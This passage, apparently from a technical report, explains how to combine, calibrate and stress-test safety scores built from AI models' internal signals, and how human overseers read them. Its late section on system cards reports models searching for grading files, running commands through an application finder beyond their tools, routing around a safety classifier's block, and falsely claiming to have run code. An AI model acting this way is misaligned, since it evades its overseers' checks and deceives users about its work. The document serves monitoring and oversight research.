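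Later studies combined whole detectors. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, converted 14 detection scores to p-values and corrected for the correlation between tests on the same image. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, examined 28 scores and found that combining scores improved detection, but only some of the 28 carried complementary information and the others were redundant.

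On language models, the clearest test of p-value combination uses outputs, not activations. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, had four models answer each question 20 times. Four existing scores measured how much the answers varied, since a model that is making things up tends to give different answers. Li and colleagues converted each score to a p-value using 1,000 questions that the model answered reliably, then applied the version of Simes' rule that allows any dependence. The table shows the share of hallucinations detected at a 10% false positive rate, averaged over the four models, on two sets of questions:

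| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 62% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 53% | 81% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 66% | 85% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 64% | 86% |
| Combined | 65% | 87% |

The combination does about as well as the best single score on each dataset, and it protects a builder from choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA, so a builder who had tested only those two models on CoQA would have picked it. Li and colleagues adjusted the rule's limit by trial to reach the 10% rate, so the results show how well the rule detects hallucinations but do not test its theoretical guarantee on false alarms.

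In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for false statements at every layer of six language models and tested three ways of reducing the layers' outputs to one score on three datasets. The equal average beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 5.2 points of AUROC. Weights fitted to the data did 0.08 points worse than equal weights on average, and 0.2 to 9.2 points worse when the data for fitting them was cut to a sixteenth.

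In this experiment the evidence was spread over many layers, as in the bottom row of the sum-and-maximum table. Replacing the mean with the median, or dropping the most extreme layers before averaging, changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points, so a few unusual layers can't explain the result. In contrast, only a handful of the attention heads described earlier contain the signal, and averaging over all of them loses it. Neither result shows how to combine probes for different dangers, and none of these language-model experiments compares a sum with a corrected maximum on that problem.

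The same tests can also show whether a whole model has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares two samples of language model text on many features, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then uses either a Bonferroni correction or Fisher's rule to decide whether both came from the same model. The method would work equally well with probe readings, but a significant difference would show only that something changed, not that the model became less safe.

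### When harmful transcripts are rare

Suppose 100 transcripts in a million are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of them and has a 1% false positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.9%. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding each harmful transcript takes almost 19 hours.

For a share π of harmful transcripts, a detection rate T and a false positive rate F, the formula is:

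precision = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

If T stays at 90%, precision rises to 8% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and to 47% at 0.01%. In practice, stricter limits on false positives also lower the detection rate, by an amount that depends on the highest-scoring harmless transcripts.

AUROC hides this because nearly all the harmless transcripts it compares score far below any usable limit. It also stays the same however rare harm is. Two invented detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 can differ enormously in use. Detector P's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with harmful transcripts 2.33 standard deviations higher on average. Detector Q scores 90% of harmful transcripts above every harmless one and scores the rest no differently from harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 0.01% on the same million transcripts:

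| | AUROC | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 0.95 | 8 of 100 | 100 | 8% |
| Detector Q | 0.95 | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47% |

Gao found similar gaps in real monitors. One predicts whether an AI agent will obey an instruction hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the 5% limit had to hold over ten attempts at each case, which requires a much higher threshold. Two other monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, and caught 64% and 72% of cases at their 5% limits.

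The detector with the highest AUROC can be worse at low false positive rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* compares a probe with three language models prompted as classifiers, on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless security requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957, but all three language models did better on partial AUROC, which counts only false positive rates below 10%. In one of Gao's experiments, training a monitor for low false positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false positives limited to 10%, it caught more cases (81% against 78%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% against 8.7%). A similar attempt with a 5% limit failed.

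A useful report on a detector therefore gives:

- the detection rate and false positive rate at the limit it will use, with the number of cases behind each
- the unit they refer to, such as a reply or a whole task
- the expected number of true and false alarms per day, for a stated range of how common harm might be
- the rates for each main kind of traffic

The breakdown by traffic matters because false alarms can fall mostly on one group of users. In Gao's agent tests, a monitor that reads text flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases at its 5% limit. Both were among the 14 cases that involved the messaging program Slack, which makes the rate for Slack cases 14%, although two alarms are too few to estimate it well.

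### Calibrating the threshold

The builder should fix the signals, scaling, weights and combination rule before choosing the limit, then run the finished score on harmless transcripts not used in any of those choices. In *The Agent Knew*, for example, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built a monitor that averages standardised readings from five depths of a model to predict whether an agent is about to do something unauthorised. They set the limit at the 90th percentile of scores for authorised actions, aiming for 10% false alarms. On new data, the monitor flagged 7% to 14% of authorised actions and 84% to 98% of violations.

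When signals need different limits, the builder can set how strict each one is relative to the others, then move all the limits together. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses separate limits for users' requests and the model's replies because harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions. It then shifts both limits by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless sessions contain an alarm.

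A percentile from a small sample can be misleading. If the true false positive rate at some limit is α, the chance that m independent harmless cases all stay below it is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the builder needs enough cases for this chance to fall to 5%:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − α)

| Target false positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
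| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With these minimum sample sizes, the limit is the highest harmless score in the sample, so one odd transcript can push it too high to catch much. With more cases, the builder can choose a lower limit and keep the same confidence. Gao had 372 harmless cases in one experiment and could use the twelfth-highest score for a 5% target.

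The cases also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task are not. In an experiment with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks. That was too few to target a false positive rate of either 5% or 10%, so the procedure set no threshold. Without one, the monitor raised no alarms, and reporting a false positive rate of zero would have been meaningless.

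Even with a large calibration sample, a threshold can produce a different false positive rate on a new kind of transcript. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, the calibration data gave 95% confidence that one monitor's false positive rate was below 9%. On the test cases it was 19%, and a gap that large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same source. The rate can also be lower than expected. The cyber-misuse monitor's threshold, set for a 5% false positive rate, flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in its main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A developer whose users mostly write ordinary code could lower the threshold and catch more misuse at the same 5% false positive rate.

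A probe's own probabilities can't replace this calibration. McKenzie and colleagues found that theirs consistently rated the stakes of a conversation lower than the judging language model did, by an amount that varied between datasets. There is therefore no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5.

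## Testing whether the conclusion survives other reasonable choices

The builder of a safety score chooses the signals, a pooling rule, a scale, weights and a combination rule before setting a threshold. Another competent builder could have chosen differently at every step. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the score under the reasonable alternatives and measures how often the conclusion holds. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choices change the conclusion.

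### Listing the options and running them

The conclusion has to be specific enough for a program to check, such as "model A is riskier than model B" or "this release scores below 0.50". The builder then lists the defensible options at each step. For the four-signal score of models A and B, the list might look like this:

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Signals | All four, or all except evaluation awareness |
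| Probe | Linear, or with attention pooling |
| Pooling of the other signals | Moving average, or ten-token windows |
| Scaling | Fixed limits, or z-scores against a fixed set of transcripts |
| Weights | Any set within the experts' ranges |
| Combination | Mean, root mean square or maximum |

Internal signals involve choices that country indices don't, such as the kind of probe and which tokens it reads. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compares several kinds of probe, including one with no trained weights, which measures whether an activation vector points more towards the average positive example or the average negative one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to detect errors, tries both the last token and the mean over tokens at each layer and keeps whichever works better. Keeping the better option is sensible when building a probe,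 but a robustness test should also run the other one.

A program picks one option at random for each step in building the score, computes the score and records whether the conclusion holds. After several thousand runs, the builder reports the share of runs in which it held. If the true share is 32%, the estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce this to 0.5.

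The program should skip combinations that make no sense, such as z-scores with a root mean square. Because z-scores can be negative, squaring them would turn a reading far below average into a high risk. The OECD handbook likewise doesn't combine z-scores with the geometric mean.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests its probes by changing one choice at a time. The probes use activations from before, at and after a change to a model's written reasoning to predict how the model responds. Removing any one of these positions lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, and keeping all continuations of a question in the same part of the data changed it by less than 2 points. These results are reassuring, but changing one choice at a time can't reveal two choices that matter only in combination.

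### Models A and B under every possible weighting

Model A reads 0.50 higher than model B on reward hacking, 0.30 lower on deception, and 0.20 lower on each of the other two signals. With a weighted mean, A is riskier when

0.50 × reward-hacking weight > 0.30 × deception weight + 0.20 × (the other two weights)

Suppose the program draws weights uniformly from all possible sets that add up to 1. If reward hacking and deception were the only signals, A would be riskier whenever reward hacking had more than 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% of the weight, which happens in 62.5% of draws. Each further signal on which A reads lower multiplies this share by a similar fraction:

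share of draws = 0.50/0.80 × 0.50/0.70 × 0.50/0.70 = 31.9%

This shortcut is exact when one model reads higher on a single signal. Other cases need a simulation. It also works for other generalised means, after raising every reading to the power p, or taking logarithms for the geometric mean:

| Combination rule | Share of weightings under which A is riskier |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 10.7% |
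| Arithmetic mean | 31.9% |
| Root mean square | 57.9% |
| Maximum | 100% |

Dropping a signal also changes the result. Under the arithmetic mean, the share rises to 44.6% without evaluation awareness and to 51.0% without deception. Without reward hacking it falls to zero, because A scores lower on every remaining signal. The case against A therefore depends entirely on the reward hacking probe, so that probe most needs checking.

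### Working out which choice matters most

Suppose the developer can't decide between the mean and the maximum, and gives each an equal chance. A is riskier in 31.9% of the runs that use the mean and in all of those that use the maximum, so it is riskier in 66% of runs overall. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in this verdict comes from each choice.

Let Y be 1 if A is riskier and 0 if it isn't, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices, such as the rule. Two indices describe its influence:

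first-order index: Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E(V[Y | all choices except Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the developer settled this choice alone. Paruolo and colleagues use the same measure for the influence of a signal. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the developer settled every choice except this one. It includes interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

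For the two models, the calculation goes like this:

- The variance of Y is 0.659 × 0.341 = 0.225.
- The average of Y is 0.319 under the mean and 1 under the maximum. The variance of these two averages is 0.116, so the rule's first-order index is 0.116 / 0.225, or 52%.
- For 31.9% of weightings, A is riskier under both rules, so Y averages 1. For the rest, A is riskier only under the maximum, so Y averages 0.5. The variance of these averages is 0.054, so the first-order index of the weights is 24%.
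- The remaining 24% is interaction, because the weights affect the verdict only when the rule is the mean.

The total indices are therefore 76% for the rule and 48% for the weights. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

A developer who can settle only one more choice should settle the one with the highest first-order index, which here is the rule. If they choose the maximum, they don't need to discuss the weights. A choice can stay at any reasonable setting if its total index is near zero. A low first-order index isn't enough, because the choice may still matter in combination with others.

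With more choices, the builder estimates the indices by simulation. The method in the OECD handbook needs n × (k + 2) runs for k choices, where n ranges from the hundreds to about a thousand. Six choices would therefore need up to about 8,000 runs. These take seconds if the builder has stored each probe's scores for every token, but much longer if the program has to run the model again.

### Keeping sampling error separate

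The readings of A and B are averages over a sample of test transcripts, and another sample would give slightly different averages. The bootstrap estimates how much they would vary. The program draws a new set of the same size at random from the original transcripts, with replacement, and recomputes the score. It repeats this a few thousand times. Repeated attempts at one task should be drawn together, and if both models faced the same tasks, each draw should use the same tasks for both.

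Suppose the equally weighted score has a standard deviation of 0.30 across transcripts for each model. With 100 independent transcripts per model, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.042, and A is riskier in about 12% of bootstrap samples. With 1,000 transcripts per model, A is riskier in only about 0.01% of samples. But the share of weightings that make A riskier stays at 31.9% with any number of transcripts, because we can't determine how bad reward hacking is compared with deception by collecting more data.

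Pooling both kinds of error into one interval would hide this difference. A builder can run the bootstrap within each combination of choices and split the variance of A's lead over B, here called D:

V(D) = V(E[D | choices]) + E(V[D | choices])

The first part comes from choices about how to construct the score, and the second comes from sampling. If the second part is larger, collecting more transcripts will help, but if the first is larger, someone has to make or defend a judgement about those choices.

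The *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers the shipping links of 185 economies, gives such a breakdown. Across 1,000 simulations, the choice of weights caused 83% of the uncertainty in ranks, noise in the data 16% and the scaling method less than 1%. The ranking from every simulation had a correlation above 0.95 with the published ranking. However, Singapore's rank of 43rd was uncertain by 15 places either way, because it has excellent connections but only one port.

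A bootstrap over test transcripts treats the probes as fixed. To include the error from training, the builder also has to resample the training examples and refit each probe. Running a model on different hardware or at a different numerical precision can also shift its activations slightly, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines whether probes are robust to this. The builder can check this simply by scoring the same transcripts several times on the systems that will run the monitor.

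### How steady published indices are

The OECD handbook tests its running example, the Technology Achievement Index, on 23 countries. It varies five choices at once: the scaling method, which indicator to leave out (if any), the combination rule, the weighting scheme, and which of 20 experts supplies the weights. On average, a country moved almost three places from its published rank. These are the indices for that average shift:

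| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling method | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Indicator left out | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Combination rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so half of the variation comes from interactions. If the test had changed one choice at a time, the choice of experts and weighting scheme would have seemed to have almost no effect. The Netherlands did best with a geometric mean and weights from budget allocation, and worst with a non-compensatory rule and weights from pairwise comparisons of the indicators.

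The scaling method hardly mattered in the handbook's test, which changed the scaling formula but always used the same 23 countries. The test therefore didn't cover the kind of change in the earlier example, where adding model C reversed the ranking of A and B. A safety team should also vary which models or transcripts set the scale.

The handbook concludes that if these options reflect real disagreement among experts, the index is not robust. It then repeats the analysis assuming everyone has agreed to use a weighted arithmetic mean, and the ranking becomes much more stable. Publishing both results is good practice because a reader who rejects the arithmetic mean can use the first result, which covers more options.

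*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. An independent audit rebuilt the index in 47 ways. Forty-two of these versions combine one of seven scaling methods, one of three sets of weights, and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The other five use only ranks. But the published intervals come only from the 15 versions with linear scaling and an arithmetic mean, after dropping each country's best and worst result.

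Norway is first throughout its interval. China ranks 42nd, with an interval of 40 to 72, and South Africa ranks 77th, close to the worst position in its interval of 48 to 79. Using the geometric mean changed ranks the most, even though the audit added 50 points to each score before multiplying them, to soften the effect of zeros. Adeleke and colleagues leave the geometric mean out of the intervals because many countries score zero on parts of the survey and because the index itself uses an arithmetic mean. These are fair reasons for not using it in the index. But leaving it out of the intervals means they show the uncertainty only for readers who already accept that a strong result in one area can offset a failure in another.

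In both indices, countries at the top and bottom changed rank the least. They have fewer close neighbours to swap with, and they can move far in only one direction. The same will usually be true of AI models, so anyone reporting on twenty models should be most cautious about the middle ranks.

An interval doesn't show how often each rank occurs. Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, report two shares that do:

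rank acceptability = runs that give a country a certain rank / all runs

pairwise winning index = runs that place one country above another / all runs

With preferences from a group of university experts, Sweden ranked first among 28 countries in 74% of runs and Denmark in 26%. Reporting only that both countries had a rank interval of 1 to 2 would omit that difference. The 31.9% for models A and B is a pairwise winning index.

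### AI benchmarks under other weights

Several papers on AI benchmarks report that their rankings hold under different weights. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), AI agents run a simulated clothing shop. The score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to staying on the job. The ranking of the seven models was the same under two other weightings, except that one of them swapped the fifth and sixth models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.552 and 0.538.

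The published component scores explain why. All seven models got full marks for staying on the job, so that part can't affect the ranking. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with better business results is also more reliable, so no positive weights can reverse their order. In the remaining pair, GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than Gemini 3.8 Flash but earns less, and it moves ahead once reliability gets more than about 31% of the weight. Working this out from the components is more informative than trying two alternatives.

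*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four systems for controlling household robots respect permissions, handle failures and updates safely, and keep proper records. The ranking was the same under all three weightings tested of the score's four parts. Reversals were unlikely here too, because the best system leads by a wide margin on three of the parts, and all four systems score at least 0.997 on the other, recovery from failures. The two middle systems would swap places only if record-keeping and accountability got about 68% of the weight, with the rest shared equally.

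Rankings are less stable when models have different strengths. *aiXamine* (2026) scores language models on safety, security and privacy, and reranks its top 15 for six kinds of user. On average, 27% of model pairs change order between two kinds of user. GPT-4o ranks first for open research but 14th as a coding assistant. The top 15 are also hard to rank because selecting only high scorers removes the large gaps between models.

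Changing the weights doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of test cases. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) also varies the datasets, comparing full collections with subsets of uncorrelated datasets. In German, only one model performed well across all nine kinds of task. The equivalent check for internal signals is to leave out one type of transcript at a time, such as agent tasks, and see whether the same model still scores as safer.

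### A four-check protocol

da Silva Vieira and colleagues, whose comparison of 17 methods appeared earlier, recommend that anyone who builds a composite indicator run four checks. They wrote them for measures of wellbeing, so internal signals need some changes:

| Check | For country indices | For internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Say how far good results can offset bad ones, and at which step each requirement is met | Also say whether high is good or bad, and how the score reduces tokens and layers |
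| Vary the exponent | Compare the ranking with generalised means from the average to the minimum, using the same weights | Go from the average to the maximum if high readings are bad, and report where the verdict switches |
| Compare two profiles | Score a balanced and an extreme profile with the same average | Use one extreme danger against several moderate ones |
| Report ranges | Give each country's range of ranks over defensible alternatives | Add other probes, pooling rules and reference transcripts, and report sampling error separately |

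The comparison of two profiles needs no data and takes a few minutes. Suppose one invented model reads 0.40 on all four signals, and another reads 1.00 on one and 0.20 on the other three:

| Rule for risk scores | Balanced model | Extreme model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Root mean square | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

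A ratio below 1 on a risk scale probably means someone copied a formula meant for scores where high is good. The ratio depends on where the scale starts, so the report has to state the scale. For the Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, da Silva Vieira and colleagues find that an extreme profile scores 62% as high as the balanced profile on a scale from 0 to 1, but 90% as high on the index's usual scale from 70 to 130.

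They also say that if the ranges are narrow and the rankings closely correlated, the builder can use the simplest transparent formula. If the ranges are wide, they say the builder should either publish them or group the units, and should also explain the choice of rule and show the separate indicators beside the score. They set no cut-off for "narrow", so a safety team should choose one before it sees the results. They describe their advice as guidance, not as tested prescriptions, and their own comparison didn't vary the scaling or include errors in the data.

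The builder of a detector should report the range of detection rates across versions at a fixed false positive rate. Versions with similar rates can still disagree about individual transcripts. For example, two versions that each catch 80% of harmful transcripts might agree on as few as 60% of them. The builder should therefore also report how many transcripts get different verdicts from different versions. Those transcripts are good candidates for human review.

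### Who decides what is reasonable

A critic can object that the list of options is itself a judgement, so the test only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. A builder who wants a robust result can get one by listing very similar options. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that 10,000 random weightings hardly changed the order of five industries, but no weight could move more than 0.05 from its original value. With the same limit around equal weights, A is riskier than B in none of the draws, compared with 31.9% when the weights can take any value. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the range of weights to interpret either one.

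Someone who dislikes a conclusion can weaken it by adding implausible options. If the minimum is added to a list of rules containing the mean and the maximum, with each rule equally likely, the share of runs in which A is riskier falls from 66% to 44%. This reverses the majority result, though few people would judge a model's danger by its most reassuring signal. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because three versions of the arithmetic mean get three times the influence of one. The 66% is therefore the share of runs for a particular list of rules, not the probability that A is riskier. The table that gives a separate result for each rule is harder to manipulate.

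Excluding implausible random weights changes the result little. In half of the uniform draws, a single signal has more than half of the total weight, which few experts would accept. A is riskier in 34.8% of the remaining draws.

A modest agreement among experts can help much more. In their study of innovation, Corrente and colleagues asked experts for simple statements, such as which of two areas matters more, and sampled only the scoring models that fitted their answers. For models A and B, most of the uncertainty about weights is settled if the experts agree on whether reward hacking should have the largest weight. If they agree that it should, A is riskier in 97.8% of the remaining draws, compared with 9.9% if they agree that some other signal should.

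The list of options to test will never be neutral, but a builder can make it hard to rig. People with no stake in the result should write it, with a reason for each option, before anyone runs the analysis. If the builder publishes the readings and the code, a critic can add an option and see what changes.

### When every version agrees and is wrong

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, quotes the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that an untested index can be "constructed to tell any story". Its own ranking passes the usual tests, correlating at 0.995 with a version that uses equal weights and at 0.982 with one that uses a geometric mean. These correlations are evidence that the choice of formula matters little, but not that the indicators measure readiness. The paper acknowledges that its checks don't remove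 the index's limitations.

Safety scores have the same weakness, and it can be harder to notice. Suppose models E and F behave identically, but E writes in a more dramatic style that raises all four of its readings by 0.15. E then scores as riskier under every weighting and every generalised mean. Bootstrapping gives the same result because the style is present in every transcript. A report could truthfully state that all 10,000 runs rank E as riskier, even though the two models behave identically.

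Leaving out one signal at a time won't reveal the error either, because the other three share it. The builder has to change something outside the formula, for example by having a language model rewrite both models' transcripts in the same plain style and then scoring them again. If E's lead disappears, the signals were responding to style, and they need the validity tests described earlier before anyone combines them into a score.

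## Showing the score to the people who must act on it

Even a score that passes all these tests has no effect until somebody uses it to block a reply, open a transcript or hold back a release. Whether they act correctly depends on the score, what they see next to it, how much time they have and what authority they have.

### Oversight as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and collect evidence until they have enough to step in. The framework sets three conditions for noticing a problem and two for responding to it. The right-hand column applies them to a committee deciding whether to release model A.

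| Condition | Question | For model A |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Do overseers have the right information? | The 0.90 for reward hacking reaches the committee before the release date |
| Detection | Can they spot it? | It isn't on row 37 of a spreadsheet |
| Interpretation | Do they read it correctly? | They know what 0.90 means on this scale and how often the probe is wrong |
| Capability | Are they able to act? | Someone on the committee has the authority to hold the release |
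| Feasibility | Is there a workable action? | The developer can afford to delay and retrain |

A committee that sees only A's mean of 0.35 fails on the first condition. Failures on the last two are easier to overlook. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down the roles and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the decision to the other. They also warn that giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Naming one person who can hold the release is an easy remedy.

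The framework has separate layers for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and each needs a different display. A reviewer watching an agent in real time needs to see the suspicious passage and be able to stop the agent. Developers need to see trends across thousands of transcripts, and a compliance officer needs to see the current limits and a record of who overrode them.

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect an overseer's results: how well the evidence distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones, and how much evidence the overseer demands before acting. Suppose an overseer's level of concern follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless cases and d for harmful ones.

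| Overseer | d | Acts above | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| Reads the same transcript after seeing a green light | 1.5 | 2.0 | 31% | 2% |
| Has better evidence | 2.5 | 2.0 | 69% | 2% |

The green light makes the second overseer less easily alarmed but no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. That is reasonable when the light is right, but when it is wrong, the overseer misses 69% of the harmful cases instead of 31%.

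How much evidence an overseer should demand depends on how common harm is and on the cost of each mistake. They should act when

likelihood ratio > (harmless cases / harmful cases) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If one flagged case in 20 is harmful, the overseer should act when the ratio is above 19/100, which means acting unless the evidence is at least five times as likely to come from a harmless case. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio must be above about 10, so the overseer needs fairly strong evidence of harm before acting. The right response to the same transcript can therefore depend on how often flagged cases are harmful, so a display should include the share of past alarms that proved correct.

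### How people use risk scores

Gaube and colleagues leave open which signals overseers should see and in what form. Some relevant experiments come from criminal justice, where officials use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied how people use such scores, recruiting participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants made predictions about individual defendants, and some also saw the prediction of a model trained on historical data. Payments rewarded honest predictions. Afterwards, participants rated their own performance and the model's.

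*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk abstract on these experiments and similar ones about loans, reports that the scores led participants to make more biased decisions and become more risk-averse. Greater risk aversion can do damage even if the score is accurate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that officials have to balance risk against other goals, so better predictions don't necessarily produce better decisions. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a danger score but nothing about what the user needs may stop too many harmless replies.

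Newer work on AI agents finds that people trust them too much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on tasks that included hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. So asking reviewers whether they trust a display, or feel well informed by it, can't show that it works.

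*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies of the shortcuts people take when judging AI output. Some users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A composite score makes a similar shortcut tempting, because it is quick to read and usually agrees with the longer check.

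Reviewers may also stop reading alarms when many are false. If only one alarm in 100 is correct, which is normal when harm is rare, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99% of the time. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Tracking how fast reviewers clear alarms would make the problem worse unless somebody also checks their decisions.

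These findings apply only indirectly to a score made from internal signals, because the participants were predicting what defendants would do or checking agents' work, not interpreting probes and features. The studies also don't compare a composite score with its components, or a range with a single figure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that work on what overseers do in real settings has only begun.

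A developer could run that comparison with its own reviewers, using transcripts with known answers. It would show half of the reviewers a composite score and the other half the components, then count the harmful cases each group catches and the harmless ones it stops. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of harmful cases caught, the developer would need about 170 judgements of harmful cases from each group, and more if each reviewer judges many of them. The test should include cases in which the score is wrong, because those are the cases where over-reliance is dangerous.

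The order of presentation is also worth testing. Reviewers could record a first opinion of a transcript before seeing its score, just as people who check feature labels should read the passages before the proposed explanation. This would take some extra time per case.

### How Anthropic uses internal signals

Anthropic's system cards use internal signals mainly to find and explain transcripts that people should look at. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 by Anthropic calls interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic monitored training like this:

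1. An automated pipeline used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for a list of concepts, and staff added features they had noticed in other investigations.
2. For each sampled transcript, the pipeline took the highest activation of each feature.
3. It flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a passage of fiction.
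5. After a further filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

The percentile determines how much there is to read. Among 100,000 transcripts similar to the calibration set, each feature flags about 1,000, whether or not anything is wrong. At ten minutes each, those take about 167 hours to read per feature, so it is hard to do without the clustering. But nobody reads the transcripts Claude discards, and Claude may share a blind spot with the model it is checking. Reading a random sample of them would give some idea of how many the filter should have kept.

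Anthropic describes three of the episodes this process found. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched for files about how its task would be graded, which it eventually found. In another, the model couldn't complete a web browser task with its tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active at the time. The examples show that the method can find real problems, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of the flagged transcripts were concerning.

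An incident from internal use, in the same card, shows why reviewers need more than the feature values. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted that the block was appropriate, then wrote the script so that the user could add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. But a second tool, which translates activations into text, produced the description "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked circumventing a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. A score that counted those features as deceptive intent would have been misleading. The translations can contain invented details, so they aren't conclusive either.

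By September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had reversed the order. Behavioural monitoring first picked out suspicious transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator then read translated activations, looking for places where they differed from or added to what the model had said. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Each behaviour was also rated from one to five for how much the internal state revealed about the model's motives.

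In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The translated activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have caught this lie from the transcript alone, but the activations help distinguish a lie from a mistake.

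Reviewers who choose transcripts by the model's internal features can find one whose text looks innocent, while those who choose by behaviour mostly end up explaining transcripts that already looked bad. In November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed every test transcript for Claude Mythos 5.2, so there was no need to choose among them.

Signals can be much less accurate when they are used to choose what people read than when they are used to issue verdicts. If three of 100 flagged transcripts contain real misconduct, the flags are still useful to reviewers, although the other 97 transcripts take about 16 hours to read. Automatic verdicts of misconduct based on the same flags would be wrong 97 times. Missed cases do equal damage either way, so reviewers still need to read some randomly chosen transcripts.

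### One headline number among dozens

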